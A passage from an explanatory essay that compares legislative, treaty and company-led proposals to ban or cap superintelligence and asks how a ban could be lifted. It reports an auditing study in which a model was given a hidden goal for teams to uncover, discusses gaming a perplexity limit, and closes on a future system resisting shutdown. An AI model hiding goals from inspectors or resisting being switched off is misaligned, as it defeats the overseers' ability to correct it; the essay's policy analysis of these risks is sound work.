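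This confirms half of Ball's prediction, since the ban does stop research. His fear of an unchecked world authority fits less well, because the United States and China would each verify the other's compliance independently. They would start as the only members of an executive council that could admit others. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but consider the present course worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict publication of nuclear research. Still, a country outside the council might see little difference between it and an unchecked authority, because that country would have no vote on rules that both superpowers were ready to enforce, with sanctions first and stronger means if those failed.

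They leave the terms for ending the agreement open but suggest several. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems in their field and an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse, and a single, globally monitored project would build the superintelligence. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Public consent is not on the list. Specialists also dropped that condition when they wrote the procedure for germline editing.

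| | Data center bill | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence and systems with precursor traits; other advanced AI for a time | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research toward superintelligence |
| Who judges safety | Federal reviewers | A new department with expert advisers | Member governments, led by the US and China |
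| What the public decides directly | Whether to accept a local data center | Nothing | Nothing |
| What would end it | A later law that expressly does so | Federal rules end the pause; only repeal ends the ban | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards |
| Who can reopen the question | Congress | Congress | The executive council |

### The case against a ban

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called the Act "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative, so safety research should continue alongside the development of more capable systems. He added that China would not stop if the United States did, and that a ban would give China the lead without removing the danger.

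The tangible benefits come from AI that already exists, while the benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its risks. Castro's argument is therefore strong against the Act, which might take existing models away, and weaker against the 2025 statement, which would not affect them. His point about China is harder to answer. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The Act would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would not depend on reaching one.

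Yann LeCun has compared regulating AI out of fear of superintelligence to regulating jet airliners in the 1920s, before anyone had built a jet engine. Aviation history supports him on detailed rules. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Engineers traced the fault to metal fatigue by repeatedly pressurizing a fuselage in a water tank until it burst. Nobody could have written that lesson into law in 1920. But a simple ban on jet airliners would have harmed nobody in 1920. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the statement, whose loudest critics mostly expect superintelligence to be years away. If they are right, a ban confined to superintelligence would barely affect AI development in the meantime. The Act's precursor clause is broader. Its equivalent in 1920 would have grounded every propeller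 plane that might lead to a jet.

Some people who fear advanced AI also oppose the Act. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized the AI industry for years, rejects a permanent ban by one country. But he thinks a temporary pause of some years may be necessary, and he has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023. His position is almost the reverse of Ball's, because he would accept a ban that lasts until certain conditions are met.

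### Limits agreed among companies

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the laboratories themselves agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, and credited Jakub Pachocki with the idea.

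Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He offered to collaborate, but warned that perplexity is easy to game because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. Suppose the companies agreed that no model's perplexity on a fixed set of texts could fall below 4. A laboratory could stop pretraining at 4.1 and use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning. The model would keep gaining ability while staying within the limit. Kaplan expects a perplexity limit to push laboratories toward reinforcement learning.

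Whatever the yardstick, someone outside the companies would still have to decide what counts as adequate safeguards. Independent scientists could do that, and if nearly all of them had to agree, the companies' limits would come close to the statement's demand for consensus. The public has no obvious place in such a deal, but it might get one through antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. If the companies needed the government's permission to cooperate, Congress would have a chance to set terms, which could include public consent.

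Casar dismissed voluntary commitments in September, saying that letting companies go by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders's office lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology outran their safeguards, and says that none of them took meaningful steps to keep those promises. That is unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a partial halt in training two weeks earlier, but fairer to Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026. A company can withdraw a promise whenever competition makes it hard to keep, so an agreement among several companies would need penalties for withdrawing.

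### How could anyone lift a ban?

A series of rising limits, unlike an outright ban, would let developers study each system before building the next. Under a ban, scientists would have to use evidence from weaker machines to reach a consensus about one that nobody was allowed to build.

Suppose researchers predict how each new model will behave, and every prediction so far has been right. A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century gives a rough idea of how far to trust the next. If we knew nothing else, then after *n* successes in a row the chance of a failure next time would be

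1 / (*n* + 2).

Under Laplace's rule, the estimated chance that the next step fails is still 10% after eight successes, and it takes 98 successes to bring it down to 1%. No one is likely to build 98 generations of AI just to establish a record. The rule also assumes that every step is like the ones before, but the step to a system more capable than its testers may not be.

A good theory can make up for missing trials. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons by exploding them in 1992, and has since had to judge by other means whether its bombs still work. The directors of its weapons laboratories report on this every year, relying on computer models, experiments on weapon parts, and the records of more than a thousand earlier explosions. Alignment researchers still lack such a theory, and they have no records of superintelligences to draw on.

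Tests on weaker systems are most useful when they reveal failures. If a training method can't keep a small model honest, there is little reason to trust it with a large one. Successes are weaker evidence about larger models, but researchers can at least measure how often they catch a problem they have planted themselves. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's inner workings or training data, failed. A government could use many such trials, with increasingly well-disguised goals, to learn how reliable the inspectors were. It still wouldn't know whether a superintelligence could hide a goal better than any person had.

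A carelessly written ban would block even this work. Read literally, the precursor clause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime to possess a model trained to deceive, even if the purpose was to study deception. The treaty is less restrictive, since it would let researchers examine existing models and train small ones by approved methods. But capability and safety research are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer, began as alignment research and then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. An official who had to classify it in advance might well have banned it.

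The AI companies plan instead to get the evidence by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but call it "an irresponsible gamble". An early system might not be able to solve the problem, and a system capable of solving it might be too dangerous to trust. Their treaty would stop development before such systems exist, so human researchers would have to do most of the work, perhaps over decades.

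The ban could also end in stages. Scher and colleagues' idea of a single monitored project implies that governments would lift the ban for one builder and keep it for everyone else. That project could raise its training limit a little at a time and publish its predictions before each increase. Scientists and the public could decide whether to approve each increase only after seeing the results of the last one, so they would be judging a system slightly more capable than one they had already examined. At some point, though, the next system would be able to resist being switched off, and no earlier test would have shown what a system does once it has that ability.
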